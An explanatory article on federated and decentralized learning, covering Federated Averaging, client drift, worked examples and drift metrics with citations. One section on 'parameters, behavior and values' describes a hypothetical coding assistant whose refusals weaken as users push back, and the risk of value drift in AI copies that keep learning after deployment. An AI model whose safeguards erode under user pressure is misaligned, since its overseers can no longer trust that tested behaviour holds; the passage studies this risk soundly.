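# Client drift and model divergence in federated and decentralized learning

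## How one model is trained in many places

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays in many places. Phones, hospitals or data centers each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the changed copy to a server, which combines the copies into one model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and introduced the algorithm on which most later work builds. In their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) list Google's Gboard phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" classifier among its early uses. Decentralized learning has no server, and participants share model updates directly with one another. In both settings, copies trained separately on different data tend to diverge, which researchers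 call client drift, and averaging them can produce a worse model than training on all the data together.

### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The smallest network that McMahan and colleagues trained had 199,210 of them; large language models have billions or more. The parameters, listed in order, form a vector $w$, which is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Two copies of a model move apart when the distance between their points grows.

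The loss is a number for how wrong the model is. For a keyboard that predicts the next word, the loss on a sentence is high if the model gave little probability to the word that the user went on to type. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss low, and it does so by small steps. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up. A gradient step moves each parameter a little the other way:

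$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F(w)$$

Here $F$ is the average loss, $\nabla F$ its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 2.0, its entry in the gradient is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step changes it to 1.6. In practice, computing the gradient on the whole dataset would take too long, so each step uses a small random batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

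A replica is one of several copies of a model that are trained separately and later combined. A client is the device, institution or data center that trains a replica on its own data.

### Replicas in lockstep

Data-parallel training, the usual way to spread one training run over many chips, keeps all copies of the model identical throughout. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, each processor holds a full copy of the parameters and computes a gradient on its share of each batch of examples. The system then combines these gradients and sends the result back to every processor, so they all make the same update.

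If the portions are equal in size, the combined gradient equals the one that a single machine would have computed on the whole batch, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), another textbook, checks this on a small network with a batch split into four. Every parameter's gradient agrees with the single-machine value to within $1.49 \times 10^{-8}$, which is rounding error.

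At every synchronization, each chip has to exchange a block of numbers about as large as the model (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). This is tolerable inside a data center with fast links, but harder on phones. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would upload at 1 MB per second or less and join only a few rounds a day, when plugged in and on free wi-fi. They therefore let each phone do much more work between exchanges.

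### Federated Averaging

Let there be $N$ clients, let client $i$ hold $n_i$ examples, and let $n$ be the total. (McMahan and colleagues use $K$ for the number of clients; most later papers keep that letter for local steps, or write $H$.) The goal is one set of parameters with a low loss on everybody's data:

$$F(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n} F_i(w)$$

$F_i(w)$ is the average loss on client $i$'s own examples. The weights $n_i/n$ make $F$ the same function that one would minimize after pooling all the data on one machine, so the global objective ignores where the data sits. Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, tries to minimize it in rounds:

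1. Broadcast. The server picks a group of clients $S_t$ for round $t$ and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Local steps. Each chosen client starts from $w_t$ and takes $K$ gradient steps on batches of its own data, ending at parameters $w_{t+1}^i$.
3. Weighted average. The clients send their parameters back, and the server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its data:

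$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^i$$

4. Repeat. The server discards the separate replicas and broadcasts $w_{t+1}$, until the engineer in charge stops the run.

In the original version, a client makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ examples, so it takes $K = E n_i / B$ steps, and clients with more data take more steps. A replica's total change in a round, $w_t - w_{t+1}^i$, is called a pseudo-gradient because a server can treat it as one large gradient.

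With $K = 1$, each client using all of its data and everyone taking part, the procedure is data-parallel training again:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n}\bigl(w_t - \eta \nabla F_i(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \nabla F(w_t)$$

The identity holds because every client computes its gradient at the same point $w_t$. From the second local step on, each client computes its gradient at a different point, so the average of the replicas no longer matches the result of taking the same number of steps on the pooled data.

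Averaging can fail without the common start in step 1. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. When the two began from different random parameters, averaging them gave a bad model. When they shared a starting point, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

The method can reach a target accuracy in fewer rounds. On the digit task, a larger network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with a single step per round, and as few as 18 with many local steps, provided that the images were shuffled among clients. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the largest reduction was from 483 rounds to 173, and some settings with several local steps needed more rounds than a single step did. By contrast, a language model trained on Shakespeare, with each speaking role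 as a client, gained more from local steps on the naturally divided text (3,906 rounds down to 41) than on a shuffled version (2,488 down to 192). Nearly a decade later, Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, still calls the algorithm, which theorists know as Local SGD, arguably the most popular in the field.

### With a server and without one

Avent and colleagues estimate that federated learning on phones involves a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each phone will probably join a training run only once. The version for institutions, such as hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records, has 2 to 100 clients, which are almost always available and can store their own state between rounds. Both versions use a central server and have a single global model after each round.

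Without a server, there is no official model. Each client takes one or more training steps, then averages its parameters with those of a few neighbors in a network. The replicas differ between exchanges, and usually after them too, but they gradually approach agreement. *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the replicas share one state again if every client exchanges with every other client. Agreement takes longer in sparser networks.

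Large language models have begun to move from lockstep training toward the federated pattern. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group of chips takes $K$ steps alone, then the groups' pseudo-gradients are averaged and passed to a second optimizer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning and reports the same problem, that with more local steps the replicas diverge further and the final model gets worse. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, lockstep training remains the norm for these models, but one failed component can stall the entire run. The team chooses to keep training through failures, even though the chips then no longer all have the same weights. In its tests, the resulting models performed about as well as data-parallel ones on downstream tasks.

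### How client data can differ

Most theory starts by assuming that the data is independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every client's examples are like random draws from one common pool. In a data center, an engineer can make this true by shuffling the data. Phones and hospitals each have only the data they happen to collect, so their examples may not be IID. If each client $i$ draws inputs $x$ and labels (correct answers) $y$ from its own distribution $P_i(x, y)$, these distributions can differ in several ways.

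- Different inputs: $P_i(x)$ varies. People who write the same words by hand differ in slant and stroke width.
- Different labels: $P_i(y)$ varies. Vicente (2025), in *Modular Federated Learning*, gives the example of identical security cameras in the gardens of two countries, one of which has no cacti, so that the label "cactus" never occurs there.
- Different answers to the same input: $P_i(y \mid x)$ varies. Two people type the same opening words and mean to go on differently, or read the same sentence as friendly and as rude.
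- Different amounts: $n_i$ varies. In the Shakespeare data many roles have a handful of lines and a few have a great many.

Avent and colleagues add that inputs with the same label can differ between clients (parked cars have snow on them in winter only in some regions) and that any of these distributions may shift over time. Real datasets probably mix all of these differences.

The expected harm depends on how the clients' data differ. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, studied a linear model in which clients see different inputs but the same rule links input to answer everywhere. They proved that with very many clients, Federated Averaging converges to the right parameters undisturbed, however strongly the clients' gradients disagree. When the right answer for the same input differs between clients, no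 single model can suit everyone, and Avent and colleagues think some personalization may be essential.

The second case is closest to a conflict of values, in which two clients reward opposite choices in the same situation. Most of the artificial experiments that Avent and colleagues surveyed split the data by label instead, as in the two-digit test. A client in such an experiment may have no examples of sevens, but its data doesn't contradict how other clients label them.

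### Parameters, behavior and values

The idea that parts of one mind might drift apart is older than federated learning. In 1996, Anders Sandberg argued in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, a post to the Extropians, a mailing list of futurists, that a mind spread over great distances would be very slow unless its parts had much autonomy. A year later, in *Re: goo prophylaxis: consensus*, a contributor named Forrest doubted that a planet-sized computer could keep a single identity, because with a long enough signal delay, one center might develop a will and outlook quite unlike another's.

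A modest version of that design is now plausible. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes how memory features that let an AI system adapt after release are already in wide use, while methods for changing its weights after release are still being researched. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on agents that learn on the job, predicts that working copies will share a memory bank or even weight updates. If many such copies work on different jobs and rarely synchronize, the result resembles a federation with a very large $K$.

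Copies that learn on the job differ from phones running Federated Averaging in two ways. Federated Averaging has a fixed objective $F$, so one can judge drift by how far the averaged model ends up from the minimum of $F$. Nobody has written down such an objective for these copies; in the post's account, each is in effect training to do well at whatever work it has. The second difference is in how the replicas are used. Avent and colleagues stress that the half-trained replicas on phones exist only for training, and that users get a model only after a separate launch with quality checks. A working copy acts on its drifted parameters all the time between synchronizations.

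Would results on replicas show whether the parts of such an AI would keep the same values? Three things can differ between two replicas, and any one of them can differ without the others.

A model's parameters are the numbers in $w$, and the distance between two copies' parameters can be measured directly. Its behavior is what it does with a given input. Swapping two units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. The digit networks that started from different random points were about equally accurate, but their parameters were arranged so differently that their average failed. Conversely, a large enough change to a single output parameter can make a classifier give the same answer to every input.

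A model's values are the stable dispositions that determine what it pursues, refuses and prioritizes, as far as its behavior shows them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its security tests and then keeps learning from its users. In one version, it learns more about software exploits from legitimate security researchers, so its answers change although its values may not. In another, its refusals weaken as users push back, which changes what it is disposed to refuse. This kind of change is called value drift. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal fear that it will generally occur if developers modify an aligned system often enough and check it only with unreliable measures.

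Keeping values also means something different from keeping knowledge. A test can show that a model has forgotten a fact. But when new preferences conflict with old ones, somebody has to decide which should prevail, according to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models. Averaging replicas settles such conflicts arithmetically, weighting each replica by how much data its client holds.

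There is more evidence about how replicas' parameters diverge than about how their behavior does. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (late 2025) observed that comparisons of DiLoCo with data-parallel training looked mainly at loss and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and had little on how the models performed tasks after fine-tuning. The Google team's results have since filled in some of that gap. But two replicas can predict text equally well and still differ in whether they refuse a request. Detecting this requires testing both replicas and their average on the same request.

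## Why replicas drift apart

If each client takes only one full-gradient step per round, averaging the replicas matches training on the pooled data. Further local steps introduce errors. Each client's loss has its own minimum, the parameters that best fit that client's data. All replicas start the round at the same point, and each then moves toward its own minimum. Their average therefore moves toward the mean of those minima, which is usually not the minimum of the joint loss. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) describes this movement as client drift.

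Drift does not depend on bad luck with batches or on absent clients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that it can slow Federated Averaging even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. They define its size as the mean squared distance of the replicas from the point $x$ where the round began:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\|y_{i,k}-x\|^2$$

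Here $y_{i,k}$ is client $i$'s replica after $k$ local steps. $\mathcal{E}$ measures all movement, useful or not. Clients with identical data would move together toward a good solution, and $\mathcal{E}$ would still be above zero. So replicas can drift a long way without harming their average, and a small example shows when they do harm it.

### Two clients, one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter $x$, which predicts $x$ times its input. Client 1 has one example, with input 1 and correct answer 0. Client 2 also has one, with input 3 and correct answer 30. With half the squared error as the loss, this gives

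$$f_1(x) = \tfrac12 x^2, \qquad f_2(x) = \tfrac12(3x-30)^2 = \tfrac92(x-10)^2$$

Client 1's loss is lowest at $x = 0$ and client 2's at $x = 10$. The curvature of a loss, its second derivative, is the rate at which its slope changes with $x$, and it is 1 for client 1 and 9 for client 2. The joint loss is the average of the two, with slope $\tfrac12[x + 9(x-10)] = 5x - 45$, so its minimum is at $x = 9$. This is close to client 2's minimum because client 2's loss rises nine times as steeply away from its minimum.

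Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and both replicas start at the right answer, 9. The slopes there are 9 and −9. After one step, client 1 is at 8.1 and client 2 is at 9.9, so their average is still 9. At these new points the slopes are 8.1 and −0.9, because client 2 has almost reached its minimum while client 1 is still far from its own. The second step takes them to 7.29 and 9.99, with an average of 8.64. The average moved away from 9 because the slopes stopped canceling once the clients were at different points.

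The same reasoning gives the point where Federated Averaging settles after many rounds. A local step multiplies the distance between client $i$'s replica and its minimum $x_i^*$ by $1-\eta a_i$, where $a_i$ is the client's curvature. After $K$ steps from $x$, the replica is at

$$y_i = x_i^* + (1-\eta a_i)^K (x - x_i^*)$$

so it has moved by

$$y_i - x = c_i\,(x_i^* - x), \qquad c_i = 1-(1-\eta a_i)^K$$

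The number $c_i$ is the share of the way to its own minimum that client $i$ covers in one round. The server's model stops changing when these movements add up to zero, which happens at

$$x_\infty = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, x_i^*}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The true joint minimum has the same form, with $a_i$ in place of $c_i$. When $K=1$, $c_i = \eta a_i$, so $\eta$ cancels and the two points coincide. As $K$ grows, every $c_i$ tends to 1, and the settling point tends to the plain mean of the clients' minima, which is 5 here.

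| Local steps $K$ | Client 1 covers | Client 2 covers | Settling point | Joint loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 8.39 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 7.09 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 5.32 | 56.3 |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 5 | 62.5 |

Client 2 should have nine times as much influence as client 1. But no client can move past its own minimum in a round, so client 2 makes nearly all its progress in the first step or two, and client 1 catches up in later steps.

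More rounds do not help. With $K=5$, each round removes about 70% of the remaining distance to 7.09, so the training curve flattens quickly, as if training had succeeded. A smaller learning rate helps. At 0.01, five local steps settle at 8.85, though each round makes less progress. Patel simulated five clients in two dimensions and found a threshold at a learning rate of about $1/(HK)$, where $H$ is the largest curvature. Above it, the settling point approached the mean of the clients' minima as $K$ grew; below it, the settling point approached the true optimum. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) also recovers the true optimum by shrinking the learning rate as $K$ increases.

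### Disagreement without bias

If both clients instead have input 1, with answer 0 for client 1 and 10 for client 2, their losses are $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac12(x-10)^2$. Both have curvature 1, and the joint minimum is 5. The slopes differ by 10 at every $x$, and would differ by 1,000 if client 2's answer were 1,000. Yet $c_1 = c_2$ for every $K$, so the settling point is always the true joint minimum. After 20 steps from 5, the replicas are at 0.61 and 9.39, close to their limits of 0 and 10, and their average is exactly 5.

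Disagreement between clients biases the average only when their minima and curvatures both differ and they take more than one local step with a learning rate that is not tiny.

Patel notes that for a linear model with squared error, curvature depends only on the inputs. The answers determine where the minimum is. In Wang and colleagues' setting, one rule produces all the answers, so the clients' minima coincide and the weights $c_i$ do not matter. Clients with the same inputs but contradictory answers have equal curvature, so averaging finds the exact compromise. Bias appears when both the inputs and the rule differ across clients.

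Contradictory answers are the case closest to a conflict of values. In this simple model, Federated Averaging handles them just as pooled training would, and the result suits neither client. An unbiased average would therefore not show that the clients agree.

It is also debatable whether 9 was the better answer in the first example. Client 2 counted nine times as much because its input was 3 and not 1, which could just reflect the choice of units. Patel describes the shrinking influence of steep losses as implicit regularization, a side effect of the algorithm that may improve the result. For example, if one client's loss is extremely steep because its data is faulty or malicious, taking many local steps keeps that client from dominating the others.

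### Curvature in many dimensions

In a model with many parameters, curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which can be large in some directions and small in others. Patel's thesis proves that for bowl-shaped quadratic losses with Hessians $A_i$ the settling point is

$$x_\infty = \Bigl(\sum_i C_i\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_i C_i\, x_i^*, \qquad C_i = I-(I-\eta A_i)^K$$

This is the two-client formula with matrices as weights. The thesis also bounds the distance between $x_\infty$ and the true optimum by a quantity proportional to $\zeta_\star\tau/\mu$. Here $\zeta_\star$ measures how far apart the clients' minima are, $\mu$ is the smallest curvature, and $\tau$ is the largest difference between two clients' Hessians:

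$$\|\nabla^2F_i(x)-\nabla^2F_j(x)\| \le \tau \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and all clients } i, j$$

$\tau$ measures the second-order heterogeneity of the problem. The bound is zero if $\tau=0$, if the minima coincide or if $K=1$. Otherwise it can be loose. For the two clients above with many local steps, it is at least ten times the actual error of 4.

With several parameters, the joint minimum need not lie between the clients' minima. Patel gives a pair of losses whose minima, with the scale set to 3, are at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, while their joint minimum is at $(-1,1)$. If both replicas train until they reach their own minima, every weighted average of them lies on the line between those two points, so no choice of weights gives the joint minimum.

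Unequal curvature can also slow training without biasing it. In another of Patel's examples, two clients share a minimum, but client 1's loss is flat along the second parameter and client 2's is flat along the first. However many local steps they take, each client gets one parameter right and leaves the other where it was. Averaging then only halves the error in each parameter, so reaching the shared minimum still takes many rounds.

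Much of the early theory could not show these effects because, to keep the proofs manageable, it assumed that the difference between any two clients' gradients stays below some constant everywhere. Patel proved that quadratic losses satisfy this assumption only if all clients have the same Hessian. In the first example above, the slopes differ by $90-8x$, which has no upper limit, so the assumption excludes the curvature differences that shift the settling point. It does allow the equal-curvature example, where the difference is always 10 and the settling point is unaffected. In *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (2026), Patel, Stich and colleagues removed the assumption for convex losses (those with no separate valleys). Their convergence guarantee requires only limits on $\tau$ and on how much the gradients disagree at the joint optimum.

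Karimireddy and colleagues emphasized gradient dissimilarity, which they wrote exactly determines the amount of drift. Their proof uses a curved loss, $\mu x^2 + Gx$, and a straight one, $-Gx$, whose slopes at the joint minimum, $x=0$, are $G$ and $-G$. After one local step from there, the first slope has shrunk and the second has not, so further steps move the average of the two clients' models away from 0. A larger $G$ moves it further, but the movement starts because the curvatures differ. In their simulations, too, Federated Averaging slowed as $G$ rose from 1 to 100 while the difference in curvature stayed fixed at 1. They later note that clients with identical Hessians can still have minima arbitrarily far apart.

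A neural network's loss is not quadratic. Its curvature changes as the parameters move, and Patel notes that this makes it hard even to write down the settling point. Neural networks also have far more parameters than any one client's data can pin down, so a client's minimum may be a whole region of equally good settings. Lucchetti and Völp (2026) suggest in *CovFedAvg* that a replica could therefore take in another client's knowledge along directions that its own data leaves open, but they add that spare parameters do not guarantee that the clients' regions overlap. Spare parameters also allow two replicas to fit their own data perfectly and still behave incompatibly on inputs that neither client's data covers.

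### Drift on identical data

Replicas separate even when all clients draw from the same pool, because each computes its gradients on different random batches. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, worked out the directions in which they separate. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the variance of the gap between one of $N$ replicas and their average at the end of a round is approximately

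$$\eta^2\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)\sigma_\lambda^2\sum_{q=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{2q}$$

where $\sigma_\lambda^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. High curvature damps old noise faster, which shrinks the sum. But noise also tends to be much stronger where curvature is high, and this usually wins, so replicas disagree most along the steepest directions.

The team tested this on three small networks (the largest a two-layer transformer), each trained on 5,000 examples by four replicas with five local steps. The differences between replicas did capture a substantial part of the steepest directions. Training stalled when the team kept only the part of each averaged update that lay along those directions, but keeping only the rest worked almost as well as the full update. In these networks, the directions in which replicas disagreed most contributed little to learning, and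 a large distance between replicas could be mostly noise that averaging reduces.

Gradient noise can also bias the average, unless the losses are quadratic. A quadratic loss is equally steep on both sides of its minimum, so random displacements cancel on average, but they don't cancel when one side is steeper than the other. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) shows that noisy gradients cause a bias even when clients have identical data. When the data differs, the total bias is, to first order, the sum of a part due to noise and a part due to heterogeneity.

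### How the gap builds up over rounds

The settling point is where training ends. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, studied how far Federated Averaging diverges during training from a centralized run that starts with the same parameters and takes the same number of steps on the pooled data.

They consider classification in which clients hold different proportions of the classes, but examples of any given class look alike everywhere. Let $p_i(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in client $i$'s data and $p(c)$ its share overall. The client's distance from the population is

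$$D_i = \sum_c |p_i(c)-p(c)|$$

which Zhao and colleagues call the earth mover's distance. It is 0 for a client with the overall mix and 1.8 for a client that holds only one of ten equally common classes.

In a local step, the gap between a replica and the centralized model can grow for two reasons. First, the models are already at different points, so they would get different gradients even from the same data. If the gradient for class $c$ changes by at most $\lambda_c$ per unit of distance, this difference multiplies the gap by at most $a_i = 1+\eta\sum_c p_i(c)\lambda_c$. (Here $a_i$ is a growth factor, not the curvature from the two-client example.) Second, the client has a different mix of classes, which adds at most $\eta g D_i$ to the gap, where $g$ is the largest gradient for any class.

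Chaining $K$ such steps and averaging the replicas gives the proposition. In slightly simplified form, with $\Delta_m$ for the gap after the $m$-th synchronization, it is

$$\Delta_m \le \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\Bigl[a_i^K\,\Delta_{m-1} + \eta\, g\, D_i\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}a_i^{\,j}\Bigr]$$

The first term is the old gap, amplified by another round. The second is the new gap caused by the difference in data. When $K=1$, the sum in the second term is empty, which is consistent with single-step averaging being exact.

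Suppose every $\lambda_c$ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, $K$ is 5 and each client holds one class of ten. Each round then multiplies the existing gap by at most 1.61 and adds at most $0.92g$, so the gap is at most $0.92g$ after one round, $2.40g$ after two and $4.78g$ after three.

These are upper bounds, and real training can stay far below them. Because $a_i$ is always at least 1, the bound can never shrink a gap, whereas gradient steps in a bowl-shaped loss pull nearby models together. In the equal-curvature example, the averaged model matches the centralized run exactly in every round, although the clients' data contradict each other. The proposition identifies what can contribute to the divergence, but the evidence that divergence actually rises with $D_i$ is experimental and comes from Zhao and colleagues' tests on three datasets.

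### Different starting points

The proposition assumes that all clients start each round with the server's model. If they start at different points, each client's starting gap replaces $\Delta_{m-1}$, and the factor $a_i^K$ applies to it even when $D_i$ is zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that replicas with different starting points can diverge widely and lose accuracy even on perfectly shuffled data.

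Training on a loss with a single valley would soon erase such differences. Client 1 in the first example keeps only 12% of its initial distance from its minimum after 20 steps. But the loss surface of a neural network has many valleys. A simple example is the loss $(x^2-1)^2$, which has minima at −1 and 1. If two replicas train on identical data from 0.4 and 0.6, both end near 1, and so does their average. If they start at −0.5 and 0.5, they end near −1 and 1. Each replica then has a loss close to zero, but their average is 0, where the loss is 1, higher than at either starting point. Averaging McMahan and colleagues' digit networks failed in the same way when the networks started from different random parameters.

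In Federated Averaging, the broadcast resets replicas to a common state. Replicas that are never reset this way start each period of separate training with the gap left by the previous one.

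## Measuring how far replicas have drifted

Drift between two replicas can be measured in their parameters, gradients, internal features or outputs, and replicas that are close by one measure can be far apart by another.

### Distance from a centrally trained model

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the averaged model and its centrally trained counterpart, $w^{\text{SGD}}$, relative to the size of the latter, and called it weight divergence:

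$$\text{weight divergence}=\frac{\|w^{\text{FedAvg}}-w^{\text{SGD}}\|}{\|w^{\text{SGD}}\|}$$

The experiments used small convolutional networks on three ten-class datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photographs (CIFAR-10) and recordings of spoken command words. Ten clients held equal shares of the training data, and all took part in every round. With shuffled data, Federated Averaging came within two points of SGD's accuracy on each dataset. When each client held only one class, accuracy fell by up to 11 points on the digits, 51 on the photographs and 55 on the spoken words. With two classes per client, the drops were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

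Five passes over the local data did no more harm than one, but even one pass meant 50 local steps, because each client had 5,000 photographs and used batches of 100. Starting from a network that SGD had already trained on the photographs did not prevent the damage either. Its accuracy fell to 62% when clients that each held one class continued the training.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the skew gradually, from $D=0$ (every client has the overall mix of classes) to $D=1.8$ (one class each).

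| Label skew $D$ | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.764 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy (%) | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 92.2 |
| Photographs | 81.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 54.4 | 44.0 |
| Spoken words | 85.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 | 58.3 | 44.8 |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs when $D$ is near its maximum. When $D$ is above 1.6, only one class can be over-represented at a client, and its share is $D/2+0.1$. A client at 1.62 has 91% of its data in one class, and one at 1.764 has 98.2%. On the photographs, removing the last 9% of data from other classes lowered accuracy by 25 points.

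Weight divergence after the first round also rose with $D$ in every layer of all three networks. But its size is hard to compare between models. It was much higher for the network trained on photographs than for the one trained on spoken words, yet both lost about the same accuracy (37 and 40 points in this experiment).

Because a little mixed data helps so much, Zhao and colleagues proposed giving some to every client. They divided 40,000 photographs among ten clients, each holding one class, and built a shared set of 4,000 others with equal numbers from each class. The server trained a starting model on the shared set, then sent each client that model and a random half of the set. Accuracy rose from 44% to about 73%. They describe this as sharing 5% of the data because 2,000 images is 5% of the clients' combined total, but it is a third of each client's training data and lowers $D$ from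 1.8 to 1.2. The starting model alone reached about 60%, so much of the gain came from central training on the shared images.

Accuracy is a less reliable measure of client drift when only some clients take part in each round, because the mix of data also changes from round to round. *FedEve* (2025) calls this change period drift. Its experiments split a dataset among clients using a common method in which a parameter $\alpha$ sets the skew. At $\alpha=100$, all clients have nearly the same mix of classes, and at 0.1 or below, a few classes dominate each client's data. At $\alpha=0.01$, Federated Averaging with client drift alone did about as well as on shuffled data. Period drift did more harm, and the two together did the most. A training run on phones can therefore lose accuracy mainly because different phones join each round.

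### Comparing gradients and updates

Weight divergence requires a second model trained on the pooled data, which federated clients usually cannot provide. It is easier to compare the clients with one another. Gradient dissimilarity does this at a single point $w$, before any local steps:

$$\zeta^2(w)=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2$$

Experimenters compute the divergence between clients' gradients at a few points during training. *SpecGradFilter* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured it layer by layer at four rounds for a small image network on CIFAR-10, among the tenth of clients active in each round. The total was 2.55 times as high at $\alpha=0.1$ as at $\alpha=100$. Even at $\alpha=100$, where clients had nearly identical class mixes, their gradients differed, so a single measurement means little without a baseline from shuffled data.

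One can also compare the clients' updates after local training. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, define drift diversity as

$$\xi=\frac{\sum_i\|m_i\|^2}{\bigl\|\sum_i m_i\bigr\|^2}$$

where $m_i$ is the change that client $i$ made to the server's model in the round. If $N$ clients make identical changes, $\xi$ is $1/N$. If their changes are equally long and at right angles, it is 1, and if the changes cancel, it is infinite. A simpler measure is the cosine of the angle between two clients' updates. *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (2025) averaged it over all pairs of ten clients and found it consistently higher for IID data in each of four layers.

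The size of an update can also depend on things other than the client's data. In some systems, weaker devices train a narrower version of the network. *Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning* (2026) found that each client's estimated divergence followed its device's capacity rather than the true skew of its labels. Heavily skewed clients might even diverge less, because a task with few classes is easy and its gradients shrink quickly.

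### Average drift at the optimum

Wang and colleagues argue that gradient dissimilarity overstates the harm. The standard proofs need to bound the error in the average of the clients' updates. They do this by averaging the sizes of the individual errors, so two errors that cancel count as two full errors. Wang and colleagues instead measure what is left after cancellation. Start every client at $w^*$, the best parameters for all the data, let each take $K$ local steps to reach $w_i^{(K)}$, and average the movement per step:

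$$\rho=\Bigl\|\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{w^*-w_i^{(K)}}{\eta K}\Bigr\|$$

This is the average drift at optimum. If it is zero, a round of local training leaves the best model where it is.

The two-client problems used above to explain drift, one with unequal and one with equal curvatures, show how the measures differ. With a learning rate of 0.1, five local steps and a start at the joint minimum, the numbers are:

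| | Curvatures 1 and 9 | Equal curvatures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dissimilarity $\zeta$ | 9 | 5 |
| Drift diversity $\xi$ | 2.0 | infinite |
| Average drift at optimum $\rho$ | 2.7 | 0 |
| Distance from the optimum where training settles | 1.9 | 0 |
| Clients' average loss at the optimum | 22.5 | 12.5 |

Drift diversity is worst in the problem where averaging works perfectly, because updates that start from the optimum should cancel. Only $\rho$ correctly separates the two cases, but it has to be read together with $K$. At 20 local steps in the first problem, $\rho$ falls to 1.7 because its formula divides by the number of steps, even though training settles further from the optimum. Wang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover that case because it requires $\eta K$ to be at most 1 divided by the smallest curvature, which here allows at most ten steps.

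They measured $\rho$ on two datasets naturally divided by user: FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters, and posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, used for next-word prediction. The true optimum of a neural network is unknown, so they substituted the result of long training with ordinary SGD. On both datasets, $\rho$ stayed near zero as $K$ grew, while the bound that ignores cancellation slowly rose. A synthetic dataset with 100 clients gave the same result, even when they changed the gradient dissimilarity drastically. During actual training on FEMNIST, at rounds 50 and 100, the bound was about ten times the real error. Both leveled off as $K$ increased, whereas in the standard theory the error grows with the square of $K$.

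Their explanation, which their linear model also assumes, is that all clients share one rule from inputs to answers. That fits handwriting recognition, since people mostly agree on which letter a handwritten character represents. It fits next-word prediction less well, because two people can continue the same words differently. In that task, the differences may instead average out over many users.

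Wang and colleagues accept that artificially split datasets, like the one-class clients above, suffer from heterogeneity. The published version of their paper limits the claim to "certain federated datasets", and they suggest that users whose $\rho$ is very large consider personalized models. *A New Theoretical Perspective on Data Heterogeneity in Federated Optimization* (2024) also concludes that gradient divergence alone can overestimate the error, because the server keeps only the average.

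A small $\rho$ does not guarantee fast training either. In Patel's example, $\rho$ is zero for two clients that share a minimum but need many rounds to reach it. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* proves more generally that limiting how much the clients' gradients disagree at the optimum is not enough for local training to beat ordinary large-batch SGD. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every client's loss curves upward in every direction.

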